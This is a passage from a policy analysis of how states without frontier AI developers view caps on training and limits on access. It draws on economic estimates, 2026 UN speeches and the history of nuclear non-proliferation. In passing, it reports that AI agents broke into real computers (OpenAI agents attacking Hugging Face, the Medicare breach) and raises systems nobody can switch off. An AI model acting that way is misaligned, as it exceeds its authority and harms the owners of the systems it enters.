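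Which state does better is a more robust result than whether each one gains or loses. Even if the user state loses 6 from delay, its net loss from the cap is only 1, compared with 3 for the developers' home state, so it would still probably resist a cap less. The difference between the states is less robust for access limits. If the limits prevent a loss of 6 from misuse against the user state, both states gain the same amount, 2.

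All the harms in the table are guesses about the future, and two governments could read the same evidence and choose very different values for *H*<sub>b</sub>. A government that thinks the danger is remote will choose a value close to zero, and by its estimate even a cap with small losses will lose more than it gains.

### Would a cap delay the cheap models too?

The main objection to the hypothesis concerns the 2 for delayed benefits. The abilities of today's frontier models later become cheap, because developers learn to run them on less hardware and use large models to make small ones. The World Bank notes that small models are typically adapted from larger ones. So a cap that prevents next year's frontier model also prevents the cheap version that a clinic in Ghana might have used a few years later, and the clinic loses that benefit even though it would never have bought the frontier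 model.

How much the clinic loses from a cap depends on how much better the later model would have been at the clinic's work, and how soon the clinic could have used it. The faster cheap models catch up with frontier models, the sooner a cap affects the people who rely on the cheap ones.

The objection is sound, but many of the benefits the World Bank describes come from models that already exist. Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana, works by text message on basic phones. In a 2024 study, two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gave pupils nearly a full extra year of learning, for about $5 per pupil. Nuru, a phone app that can work offline, diagnosed diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did in a study published in 2020. A cap introduced now would not remove either tool or stop anyone from copying it in another country.

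Local obstacles also delay many of the gains. In 2024, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lacked regular electricity and 68% lacked consistent internet access. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries. A school without power gains nothing from a better model, so for some years it might lose very little from a pause at the frontier.

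Still, better models can get around some of these obstacles. An AI tutor that speaks the local language well over an ordinary phone call can reach people who can't read. Technology also spreads faster than it used to. The World Bank estimates that poorer countries adopted steam engines after a lag of about 80 years, and computers and the internet after 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The effects of a five-year pause would therefore reach users in Brazil or India much sooner than those of a similar pause in steam engineering would have.

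A limit on the size of training runs leaves companies free to make existing models cheaper and adapt them to more languages. A limit that also covered research into better training methods could block some of that work, and the cost to users would be higher.

Among states without frontier developers, the rich ones probably lose the most from delay. They have reliable power and skilled workers, so they can use a new model almost at once. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) cites an estimate that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, compared with 40% in emerging and developing economies and 26% in low-income countries. The third row of the table, in which a state wants both kinds of limit loose, therefore seems to describe Germany or Singapore better than Malawi.

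A pause would also give workers and governments in rich countries more time to prepare for automation. Generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries, according to a World Bank press release that Cameroon Concord News republished as *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*. A government worried about unemployment might count the extra time as a benefit of the cap.

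Safety rules might even speed up adoption in some places. A health ministry that has just suffered a breach may well postpone its AI projects, and rules that prevented the breach would also have prevented that delay. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* describes a common assumption to the contrary, that putting safety first slows adoption and so costs these countries economic gains.

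### What the economic estimates can show

A real number would be more useful than the invented 2. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) both published estimates of AI's economic effects in the summer of 2026, but neither was trying to measure the cost of a pause.

In its June analysis, the World Bank reviews studies of productivity, mostly in the United States and other rich countries. For the United States, the estimates range from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point of extra growth a year. The bank then estimates how gains of various sizes would affect the world economy. In its middle scenario, productivity growth rises by 1 percentage point a year from 2026 to 2039. In all three scenarios, rich and poor countries make the same gains, an assumption the bank calls "especially optimistic" for the poorer ones. It says that few studies cover those economies and that the ones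 that do generally find much smaller gains.

*Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), an IMF paper, estimates that AI could raise productivity in Sub-Saharan Africa by 0.2% to 2.1% over ten years, and could add up to about 4% to GDP. The low figure assumes that present conditions continue, with unreliable power, few technical skills and many people working in agriculture. In *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (Global Issues, 2026), IMF staff call a gain of 0.2% of GDP "little more than a rounding error".

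These figures compare a future in which Africa makes little use of AI with one in which it makes a lot. The loss from a cap would instead be the gap between using today's models and using the better ones that the cap would have prevented. Neither set of estimates isolates that gap. The optimistic American estimate of 1 percentage point depends both on AI continuing to improve and on companies adopting it widely, so the share due to better models is unknown.

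The IMF's figures still give a rough sense of scale. Suppose AI's gains in Sub-Saharan Africa would have grown evenly over a decade, but a cap delayed all of them by two years. If the gains would have reached 4% of GDP, the region would lose about 0.8% of its GDP each year once the delay took full effect. That is a large loss for a poor region. If they would have reached only 0.2%, the loss would be about 0.04%, which would be hard to detect.

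Both calculations probably overstate what a two-year delay would cost, because Africans could keep using and adapting existing models in the meantime. They could instead be too low if future models are far more useful than the IMF assumes. But models that could transform Africa's economy within a few years would probably also be more dangerous, so a much larger *C*<sub>b</sub> in the table would come with a larger *H*<sub>b</sub>, and it isn't obvious which would grow faster.

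The gains also depend heavily on local conditions. The high estimate is about 20 times the low one, largely because it assumes better conditions and faster adoption across more of the economy. An African finance minister who wanted the benefits of AI would probably do better to put political effort into the electricity grid than into opposing a cap in Geneva. A cap would still reduce those benefits, since a good grid is more useful when there are better models to run on it. All of these gains are forecasts, and the World Bank itself says that definitive evidence of AI speeding up economic growth is "hard to find".

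### How much do access limits cost?

The same evidence also weakens the other half of the hypothesis. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says of developing countries that "they do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. If he is right, they lose less from a cap on frontier training than the objection suggests, but they also lose less from many access limits than is assumed in the table.

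How much a state loses depends largely on which access limit it faces. Restrictions on Mythos 5 make no difference to a mathematics tutor that works by text message, but they could matter a lot to the agency that protects a country's hospitals from hackers. A small quota of advanced chips would hurt Malaysia's data centre industry but would hardly affect a country that rents the little computing it needs.

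Of these limits, a ban on publishing the weights of new models would probably harm poorer countries the most. The World Bank expects these countries to benefit most from adapting existing models, and points to Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, which developers built on open models. Local developers could keep the weights they already have, so the harm would start small and grow as those models fell behind.

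The risk of sudden withdrawal is a further disadvantage, which the value of any particular model doesn't reflect. After the June 2026 directive, a ministry that planned to build a public service on an American hosted model had to allow for suddenly losing it. The ministry might pay for a second supplier, or settle for a weaker model that it could run itself.

But access limits may avert more harm than the 1 in the table. The World Bank warns that old computer systems and weak institutions leave developing countries more exposed to AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* (2026) argues that Africa is more exposed to AI's harms and has little influence over AI. This exposure and the danger of armed groups obtaining AI weapons make the fourth row, in which a state wants both kinds of limit tight, quite plausible for a country at war.

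But such a country gets this protection only if the limit is aimed at the people who threaten it. American export controls exist mainly to keep technology from America's rivals. They may do little about a militia in eastern Congo whose foreign backers can buy what they want, but can delay an order from a Congolese university. The Congolese government might reasonably want tighter rules for the militia's suppliers and looser ones for the university, a difference that would be lost if "access" were measured with a single number.

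Rich allies of the United States may fit the hypothesis least. They can use new models quickly, so they lose a lot from a cap, and they can often negotiate exemptions from access limits. With a delay cost of 6 and an access cost of 0.5, a user state in the table loses 1 from a cap on building and gains 0.5 from limits on access. It would then want the same policies as the developers' home state.

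## What have these states asked for?

We can check these guesses against what governments have said. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it. In the same week as the 2026 debate, the Security Council, the UN body responsible for international peace and security, held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems.

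If the hypothesis is right, states without frontier developers should have used that week to ask for tighter limits on building and looser limits on access. Few of them clearly asked for either. Most wanted a part in writing the rules but didn't say what the rules should contain.

### Coding the September speeches

UN speeches are often vague enough to support almost any reading, so it helps to fix a rule before looking at them. Each state gets one of three marks for each kind of limit:

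- On building, a state is *tighter* if its speaker asked for stricter rules on what developers may train, or supported slowing them down. It is *looser* if the speaker opposed such rules or claimed a right to build models.
- On access, a state is *tighter* if its speaker asked for restrictions on who may obtain models, weights, chips or computing services. It is *looser* if the speaker opposed such restrictions or asked for wider access.
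- A state is *silent* on a kind of limit if its speaker did none of these things in explicit words.

A state can ask for a voice, for a treaty with unstated contents or for money to train its officials whatever it thinks about training caps or export controls, so these requests don't show its position on either.

The speeches come from the collection by Jahangir and Hendrix, who selected statements by eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. The table covers nine of them. Pakistan's minister addressed the Security Council, and the others spoke to the General Assembly. The marks apply only to the passages the collection quotes or summarises, so a state marked silent may have been more explicit elsewhere in its speech.

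| State | What its speaker said | Building | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Takes calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but pacing must not become "gatekeeping" | Tighter | Looser |
| Argentina | Will not regulate "preemptively" | Looser | Silent |
| India | Each nation has a right to develop its own models | Looser | Silent |
| Bangladesh | Wants technology transfer, skills and affordable access | Silent | Looser |
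| Nigeria | Will not surrender its technological future to "paranoia" | Silent | Silent |
| DR Congo | Supports the UN's AI dialogue and a fund for capacity-building | Silent | Silent |
| South Africa | Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules | Silent | Silent |
| Barbados | Every state must have the chance to shape the rules | Silent | Silent |
| Türkiye | Wants a UN convention on AI | Silent | Silent |

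Thirteen of the 18 marks record silence, and five of the nine states are silent on both kinds of limit. Only Pakistan fits the whole hypothesis. Bangladesh fits the part about access, while Argentina and India contradict the part about building.

Even Pakistan's mark on building is doubtful. Jahangir and Hendrix say in one place that its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, backs the calls to pace frontier AI, and in another that he takes them seriously. A government can take a proposal seriously and still reject it. If the weaker description is accurate, Pakistan should be marked as silent on building, and none of the nine states fits.

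Argentina's position is the clearest. President Javier Milei objected to giving some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and he promised limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. India's position is less clear. Its external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. A cap that affected only the few largest training runs would leave India free to do that, but a cap as low as the one Scher and colleagues propose might not.

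India's emphasis was different a year earlier. In *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, George (2025), speaking for India in the Security Council, called for governance that would "address risks, and build trust" and for benefits "accessible to all". This sounds closer to the hypothesis, but it is too general to count as a position on either kind of limit.

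Nigeria was the hardest state to classify. Vice President Kashim Shettima didn't mention any rule about training, though his remark about paranoia sounds like opposition to caps, and Jahangir and Hendrix read it as a rejection of putting risk first. A government could give that speech and still vote to ban one especially dangerous kind of system.

### Access as a price and access as a permission

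A request for "access" can be about cost or about legal restrictions. Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh asked for *affordable* access, so the obstacle he had in mind was apparently cost. Even if the United States repealed every chip control, a university in Dhaka would still be unable to pay for a large cluster of chips. Rahman also asked for technology transfer, which can need a licence as well as money, so the mark of "looser" seems fair, though we can infer little from it about export controls.

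In the quoted passages, none of the nine speakers objected to a particular access limit, and none mentioned American chip licences or the June directive to Anthropic. Pakistan came closest to objecting when it warned about possible future gatekeeping.

The most concrete case for looser access that week came from a company, Hugging Face. Its co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council how it had fought off OpenAI's agents in July. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that the company had relied on a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools were more restricted. A health ministry under attack could easily be in the same position.

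### What silence can mean

A government that said nothing about a cap hasn't agreed to one. It may have no view yet, or it may not want to annoy the United States, which told the Security Council that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". It may also be withholding its position until a negotiation, where it could offer support for a cap in exchange for something it wants more.

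A speech in the annual debate has to cover wars, debt and the climate in about fifteen minutes. AI may get a paragraph, and few governments would use it to discuss the licensing of model weights. Jahangir and Hendrix were also choosing passages for an article, and journalists tend to choose striking ones, so the proportion of speeches with a definite position on limits could well be lower among all 128 that mentioned AI than among these nine.

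The most common request was for a say in the rules for AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, warned that bad governance could leave developing countries "dependent on technologies and rules designed elsewhere", as The Straits Times reported. A state with that say could argue for or against a cap.

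Still, these governments presumably ask for a part in writing the rules because they expect rules written without them to suit them badly. Nearly all the binding rules that other countries have made without them so far limit access, so their demand for a voice may partly be about access. This is a guess about motives, and a government worried about unsafe models could make the same request in the same words.

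Promises made in a speech are also weak evidence, because none of these states had to give anything up in September or choose between safer frontier AI and a better model next year. Better evidence would be a vote on a text with a number in it, or a questionnaire to every UN mission with separate questions about slowing development and widening access.

### Why the nine differ

The nine speeches differ in ways that seem to reflect economic interests, and they don't express a common position of the Global South. India hopes to build its own models, so it defended the right to build them. Bangladesh mostly uses other countries' technology, so it asked for cheaper technology. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa sell minerals, and both mentioned them in their speeches on AI. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's minister of international relations, called for more beneficiation, which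 means processing minerals at home instead of exporting them raw.

The previous section suggested that a country at war might want tight limits on both building frontier AI and access to it. But Congolese Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka didn't ask for either in the quoted passage from her remarks to the General Assembly. She said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide" and talked about cobalt. Her government may still want to keep AI weapons from militias.

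Japan and South Korea, the two governments left out of the table, also spoke in line with their interests. Japan pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international principles and a code of conduct that it helped launch. South Korea, which makes memory chips, proposed a Global AI Hub so that "no country or individual is excluded from the fundamental benefits of AI". Under the coding rule, both count as silent on building. South Korea comes close to counting as "looser" on access, although sharing the benefits of AI needn't mean sharing models or chips.

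### Pakistan's record

Pakistan is the only one of the nine that fits, and its other statements go back to September 2025, when Defence Minister Khawaja Muhammad Asif told the Security Council that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly". According to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*, he also wanted international law to govern the development of AI applications as well as their use, and wanted applications "without meaningful human control" to be prohibited.

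Asif was talking mainly about war. He cited Pakistan's four-day conflict with India that May, in which he said one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. A ban on weapons that act without human control would restrict what militaries do, but it would leave OpenAI or DeepSeek free to train a model of any size.

In July 2026 Dar signed an agreement in Shanghai that made Pakistan a founding member of the new World AI Cooperation Organization. Pakistan's foreign office said the country joined partly because it supports wider access to new technologies, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan backs inclusive AI Governance as Ishaq Dar attends WAIC 2026* (2026). The warning about gatekeeping followed in September.

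Pakistan returned to the subject in the Security Council on 24 November. Ambassador Syed Haider Shah said that measures taken in the name of technological security must not become tools for blocking other countries' access to technology and infrastructure, according to the Turkish news report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı* (2026). He added that all states, especially developing countries, keep their right to use technology for peaceful purposes. This is the most explicit statement on access by any of the nine, because Shah described a kind of rule and rejected it.

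Shah's demands for restraint again concerned military uses of AI. News' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems "must never be used to target nuclear command, control and communications systems". Neither report of the speech mentions pacing.

Over fourteen months, Pakistan opposed monopoly, gatekeeping and blocked access quite consistently, but showed sympathy for slowing frontier development only once. Because it is so worried about a neighbour's autonomous weapons, it might welcome a rule that kept advanced chips from that neighbour, even while objecting to similar rules against itself.

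### The Finland-Norway call

Two days before the Security Council met, the leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal that was more specific than most of the speeches. Its 22 signatories at launch represented 20 states and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Neither the United States nor China signed, and Hindustan Times noted that Britain and France had not signed either.

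The leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that require testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. And they ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

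The leaders don't ask anyone to stop training models, although the title includes the word "control". If a model crossed a threshold, they would hold a meeting. The Call is not binding, and it leaves the thresholds to later negotiation. Mandatory testing is one of the mixed rules from the first section.

The signatories are similarly cautious about access. They want to reduce risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", but they don't propose relaxing any rule to achieve this. They specify only access to knowledge about models, so a Kenyan regulator might learn how dangerous a model was without getting permission to run it. Under the coding rule, the Call is therefore silent on both kinds of limit, although it generally supports more oversight of developers and a fairer share of the benefits, as the hypothesis predicts.

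In its 2025 classification, the World Bank counted 15 of the 20 signatories as high-income, including Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The other five were Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye. Of these, only Kenya was lower-middle-income. No low-income state signed at launch, and neither did any state from Latin America or South Asia, including Pakistan.

The list makes the Call weak evidence about what poorer states want. It doesn't prove that they dislike the idea, since Finland and Norway presumably began with governments they knew well, and the Call remains open for others to join.

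The rich states' presence there is a little surprising, because they probably lose the most from any delay. The simplest explanation is that the Call wouldn't delay much. The Netherlands, a supplier, and the United Arab Emirates, a would-be host, could lose business under a cap on training, but neither would lose much if companies had to test their models and report their accidents.

Recent events probably also helped. The Call mentions AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real computers, and Australia had its own case, the Medicare breach. Anthony Albanese's office learned of the breach about two days before the Call was published with his name on it, though he may have agreed to sign earlier.

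In November, some of the same governments went further on testing. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that Finland joined other governments, researchers and large AI companies in the Paris declaration on 9 November. They pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The declaration takes up the Call's requests on testing and reporting, and it includes companies, whose cooperation the Call could only ask for. The pledge to test does not itself limit the capabilities a model may have.

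### A more generous reading

The strict coding rule may hide real preferences, and relaxing it changes some of the results. If signing the Call counts as wanting tighter limits on building and looser limits on access, South Africa and Türkiye move from silent on both to a full match with the hypothesis. If tone also counts, Nigeria is coded as wanting looser limits on building. If a request for a capacity-building fund also counts as a request for access, the Democratic Republic of the Congo is coded as wanting looser limits on access.

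India's Jaishankar also addressed access, proposing that Global South countries share the AI tools they have developed themselves, according to Outlook India. This proposal doesn't count under the strict rule because sharing Indian tools wouldn't loosen anyone's restrictions, but it does suggest that India wants AI to spread.

| Nine states | Tighter | Looser | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, strict reading | 1 | 2 | 6 |
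| Building, generous reading | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Access, strict reading | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Access, generous reading | 0 | 6 | 3 |

On the generous reading, Pakistan, South Africa and Türkiye fit the hypothesis and want tighter limits on building, while three other states want looser ones. On the strict reading, one state wants tighter limits on building and two want looser ones. On both readings, the nine states disagree about building but not about access, where none of them asks for tighter limits.

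This supports the access half of the hypothesis better than the building half. The support isn't very strong, because a government has little reason to ask publicly at the UN for restrictions on its own supply, and one that wanted restrictions on an enemy would probably ask Washington or Beijing privately.

### What governments told the UN in Geneva

Governments could explain their priorities in more detail in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a forum in which every government has an equal seat. From January, the organisers consulted governments, companies, academics and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions.

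Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a UN press release. Most of the other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means developing the skills, institutions and equipment that a country needs to use and govern AI.

This ranking is some of the best evidence against the idea that governments outside the frontier are pressing for tighter limits on building. They had months to write and could choose their own emphasis, and they put something else ahead of safety. But the release counts all governments as one group, without separating Kenya from Germany or the United States. It also doesn't give the number of governments that wrote in or show how close the ranking was. And a government that ranks safety second may still want strong safety measures.

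The results also suggest that many of the people who write to the UN about AI risk will not vote on it. If companies, academics and civil society groups mostly put safety first, an observer at these consultations could easily overestimate how much the participating governments want a cap.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue itself. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later described four areas of "emerging convergence", which appear in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

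- AI has great promise and wide-ranging effects, and countries need to build capacity as well as gain access.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so access to technology and sustained investment are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children above all, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
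- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four areas covers limits on what developers may train or systems that escape human control, though the co-chairs do call for wider access to technology. Summaries like this tend to leave out points of disagreement, so some delegations may have argued for limits on training. If they did, the co-chairs didn't see agreement forming around the idea.

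The emphasis on capacity also fits the hypothesis poorly. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the co-chairs' report stresses the need to go beyond access and build the capacity to "develop, shape and govern AI". Many of these states evidently want to become producers, whereas the hypothesis treats them as customers who want better terms. A low cap would hinder them and one set at the frontier wouldn't affect them for years, so their view of a cap may depend almost entirely on the level negotiators choose.

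*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), in which three legal scholars analyze the delegations' own statements, reaches a similar result. They found that universal access to AI technology was the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue might deliver commitments. They found very little about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security.

They also found a division over human rights. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay, a Group of 77 member, referred to human rights law in its own statement, as did Australia and the EU. So members of the bloc can differ from its common text in their own statements. The bloc also speaks jointly with China, which has frontier developers, so its joint statements are unlikely to include demands that would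 bind Chinese companies.

### China's offer

Some governments may be quiet about American access limits because they expect to get what they need elsewhere. Ten days after the Geneva meeting, China opened its own conference on AI governance in Shanghai. Participants came from more than 100 countries and international organisations, and included official representatives. EIN Presswire's *Chair’s Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) describes open source as a vital route to inclusive development. It also calls for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power" in AI, so that countries of the Global South can benefit equally.

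Those were the hosts' words, and delegations didn't endorse them just by attending the conference. But the offer changes incentives, because a country that can download a good Chinese model has less need to campaign against American restrictions. It also has a reason to be wary of a cap on building frontier AI, since an effective cap would have to bind its Chinese supplier.

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai in July and signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September. These actions are consistent, since Kazakhstan could benefit from both open Chinese models and safety tests for frontier developers. Neither required him to decide how he would vote on a cap.

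### The objection that both limits miss the point

Some critics think that arguments about building and access both distract from the companies' power. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, responded to the Finnish and Norwegian appeal by saying that society is losing control of the firms that make the technology, not of the technology itself. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported his argument that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on as before.

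Spielkamp would rather governments enforce existing laws. The EU could fully apply its own legislation, and the American government could use its anti-hacking laws. He expects the irresponsible behaviour would soon end if chief executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

This would partly substitute for a limit on building. A company that expected a huge fine whenever one of its agents broke into someone's computer would contain its agents better, and might put off training the ones it couldn't contain. The penalty would apply even if the company had no customers, as in the Medicare case. But it would come only after the damage, and a fine can't stop a system that nobody can switch off. It would also depend on prosecutors in Washington and Brussels, because a government in Kinshasa or Dhaka has little prospect of jailing the head of an American company.

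Human rights groups want to change how companies design their products. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that 180 practitioners, policymakers and advocates met at the UN's offices in Geneva the day after the Dialogue and launched a project to build human rights checks into the design of AI products. These checks concern the people a product affects, and they could apply equally to a small Kenyan lending app and to a frontier model, regardless of who is allowed to buy the model.

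The mineral exporters' complaint about power is mostly about money. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo want more of the processing, and the jobs it brings, to stay in Africa. Neither a cap on training nor freer trade in chips would achieve that. The Congo has some leverage because it could make cobalt exports conditional on investment or technology. That would also be an access limit, with an African government deciding who may buy. Suminwa linked cobalt to AI infrastructure in her speech, but in the quoted passages she didn't threaten to withhold cobalt.

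## Have states without a dangerous technology sought this split before?

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent. In the 1960s most governments had no atomic bomb and little prospect of building one, but a nuclear war could have killed their citizens too. Many asked the countries with bombs to stop adding to their arsenals, and also asked for reactors, fuel and know-how to generate nuclear power. This is close to the split in the hypothesis, except that hardly any asked for easier access to the bomb itself.

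### Vertical and horizontal proliferation

Diplomats call it vertical proliferation when a country that already has nuclear weapons acquires more or better ones, as the United States did until it had about 31,000 warheads in 1967. Horizontal proliferation happens when a new country acquires them, as China did with its first test in 1964.

A limit on vertical proliferation resembles a limit on building AI, because it restricts the leading countries even if they never share anything. A limit on horizontal proliferation resembles an access limit, because it keeps a dangerous ability from passing to others. The second comparison is inexact because a country can also make its own bomb, so a ban on new nuclear powers has to forbid making bombs as well as buying them. The AI equivalent would be an access limit combined with a building limit that exempted existing developers. Chip export licences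 come close to this.

### What the non-nuclear states wanted

States without the bomb started the campaign against its spread. Ireland raised the subject at the UN in 1958 and won unanimous support for a resolution in 1961. Even a government that never expects to have the bomb has good reason not to want its neighbours to have it.

On 19 November 1965, the UN General Assembly adopted *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1966), usually known as resolution 2028, which set out five principles for a treaty. The treaty should have no loopholes, strike "an acceptable balance" between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear powers, be a step towards nuclear disarmament, have workable means of enforcement, and leave regions free to ban nuclear weapons from their own territory.

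The negotiations took place in Geneva, in a committee of 18 nations that the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. Eight members belonged to neither superpower's alliance: Brazil, Burma, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden. In August 1966 they jointly argued that a treaty should come with, or lead to, tangible steps to halt the arms race and eliminate stocks of nuclear weapons. These steps included a complete ban on nuclear tests and an end to the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons. Several non-nuclear states also wanted the nuclear powers to promise never to attack them with nuclear weapons.

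Rich countries without nuclear weapons had their own worries about access. West Germany, Japan and Italy feared that international inspectors would hold back their nuclear industries or learn their trade secrets.

In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, where it would not be binding. Mexico responded by proposing an article that would have committed the nuclear powers to negotiate a test ban, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the elimination of stockpiles. The superpowers accepted the duty to negotiate but removed these specific goals from the article.

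### The bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Five of its articles set out most of the bargain.

| Article | Who makes the promise | What they promise | Nearest equivalent for AI |
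|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states make them | Access limit |
| II | Non-nuclear states | Not to receive or make nuclear weapons | Access limit, plus a building limit that exempts existing developers |
| III | Non-nuclear states and all exporters | To accept inspection of civilian nuclear material, and to export it only under inspection | Conditions on access |
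| IV | All parties | To respect the right to peaceful nuclear energy and help one another use it | Wider access |
| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Talks about a building limit |

The non-nuclear states had asked for a limit on the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states and got a promise of talks, with no deadline or inspections. They did better on peaceful nuclear technology, at least on paper. Article IV calls their right to it "inalienable" and commits every party to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

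Most non-nuclear states decided this was worth having. They gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb, and few of them could realistically have built one themselves.

### Why India refused

India helped negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but abstained when the General Assembly endorsed it in June 1968, and has never signed it. India's main complaint was that the treaty stopped new countries from getting the bomb while letting five countries keep building theirs. Inspectors would visit only the non-nuclear states. The treaty also stopped those states from using nuclear explosions for engineering work, such as digging canals, which many experts then thought would be useful.

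India's negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, said in 1967 that countries with civilian nuclear programmes could tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons but not in peaceful technology. He put access to technology ahead of equality in arms, and most governments have said nothing as strong about AI.

India also had a military reason. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, China had tested a bomb two years later, and no nuclear power had given India a guarantee that it trusted. So it is hard to tell how much of its refusal came from principle and how much from wanting to keep its options open. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device. A country that hopes to acquire a technology has an incentive to call limits on newcomers discriminatory, though the complaint can still be correct. In September 2026 India defended each nation's right to develop its own AI models, possibly from a similar mixture of motives.

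### Export controls after 1974

India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Nuclear exporters, including Canada and the United States, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear state unless all its nuclear activities are open to inspection. They also control exports of ordinary industrial goods, such as some machine tools, that could help make a bomb.

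Many developing countries complain that the group is a closed club whose members impose conditions beyond those in the treaty. They see this as a breach of Article IV. The suppliers reply that the treaty also obliges them not to help anyone make a bomb, and that India had shown how a peaceful reactor could be used to make one. Both sides have a point, because the treaty guarantees peaceful technology and forbids help with weapons, but doesn't settle what to do about equipment that serves both purposes.

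The group weakened its own case in 2008 when, after American lobbying, it allowed nuclear trade with India, which had built weapons outside the treaty. India got much of the access that Article IV promises to countries that give up the bomb. Pakistan, which also built weapons outside the treaty, got no exemption. Pakistan (2025) told the UN Disarmament Commission that "discriminatory policies in the nuclear domain continue to remain in vogue" and accused the largest nuclear powers of shirking disarmament.

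### The 2017 ban

Governments frustrated by the lack of progress under Article VI eventually wrote a treaty without the nuclear powers. On 7 July 2017 they adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with the Netherlands voting against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, and its preamble preserves their right to peaceful nuclear energy.

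The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is probably the clearest case of states without a dangerous technology choosing this split for themselves. They wanted to ban nuclear weapons everywhere without adding restrictions on reactors. The treaty came into force in 2021, and its first review conference is due in November 2026, as UA.News' *Komitet ONZ poparł rezolucję Japonii w sprawie rozbrojenia nuklearnego* (2026) reported. But none of the nine countries with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations or has joined, and the treaty has not led to the removal of any warheads so far.

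Most of America's allies stayed away too. Japan, Australia and Germany have no nuclear weapons but rely on American ones for protection, which a ban would take away. If 122 states without frontier developers adopted a cap on training, a rich ally that depends on American AI could be in a similar position. The developers' home states and many of the developers' best customers would then be outside the cap.

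### The 2026 review conference

Members of the NPT usually review it every five years. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026 after four weeks, the third in a row to finish without an agreed text, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*.

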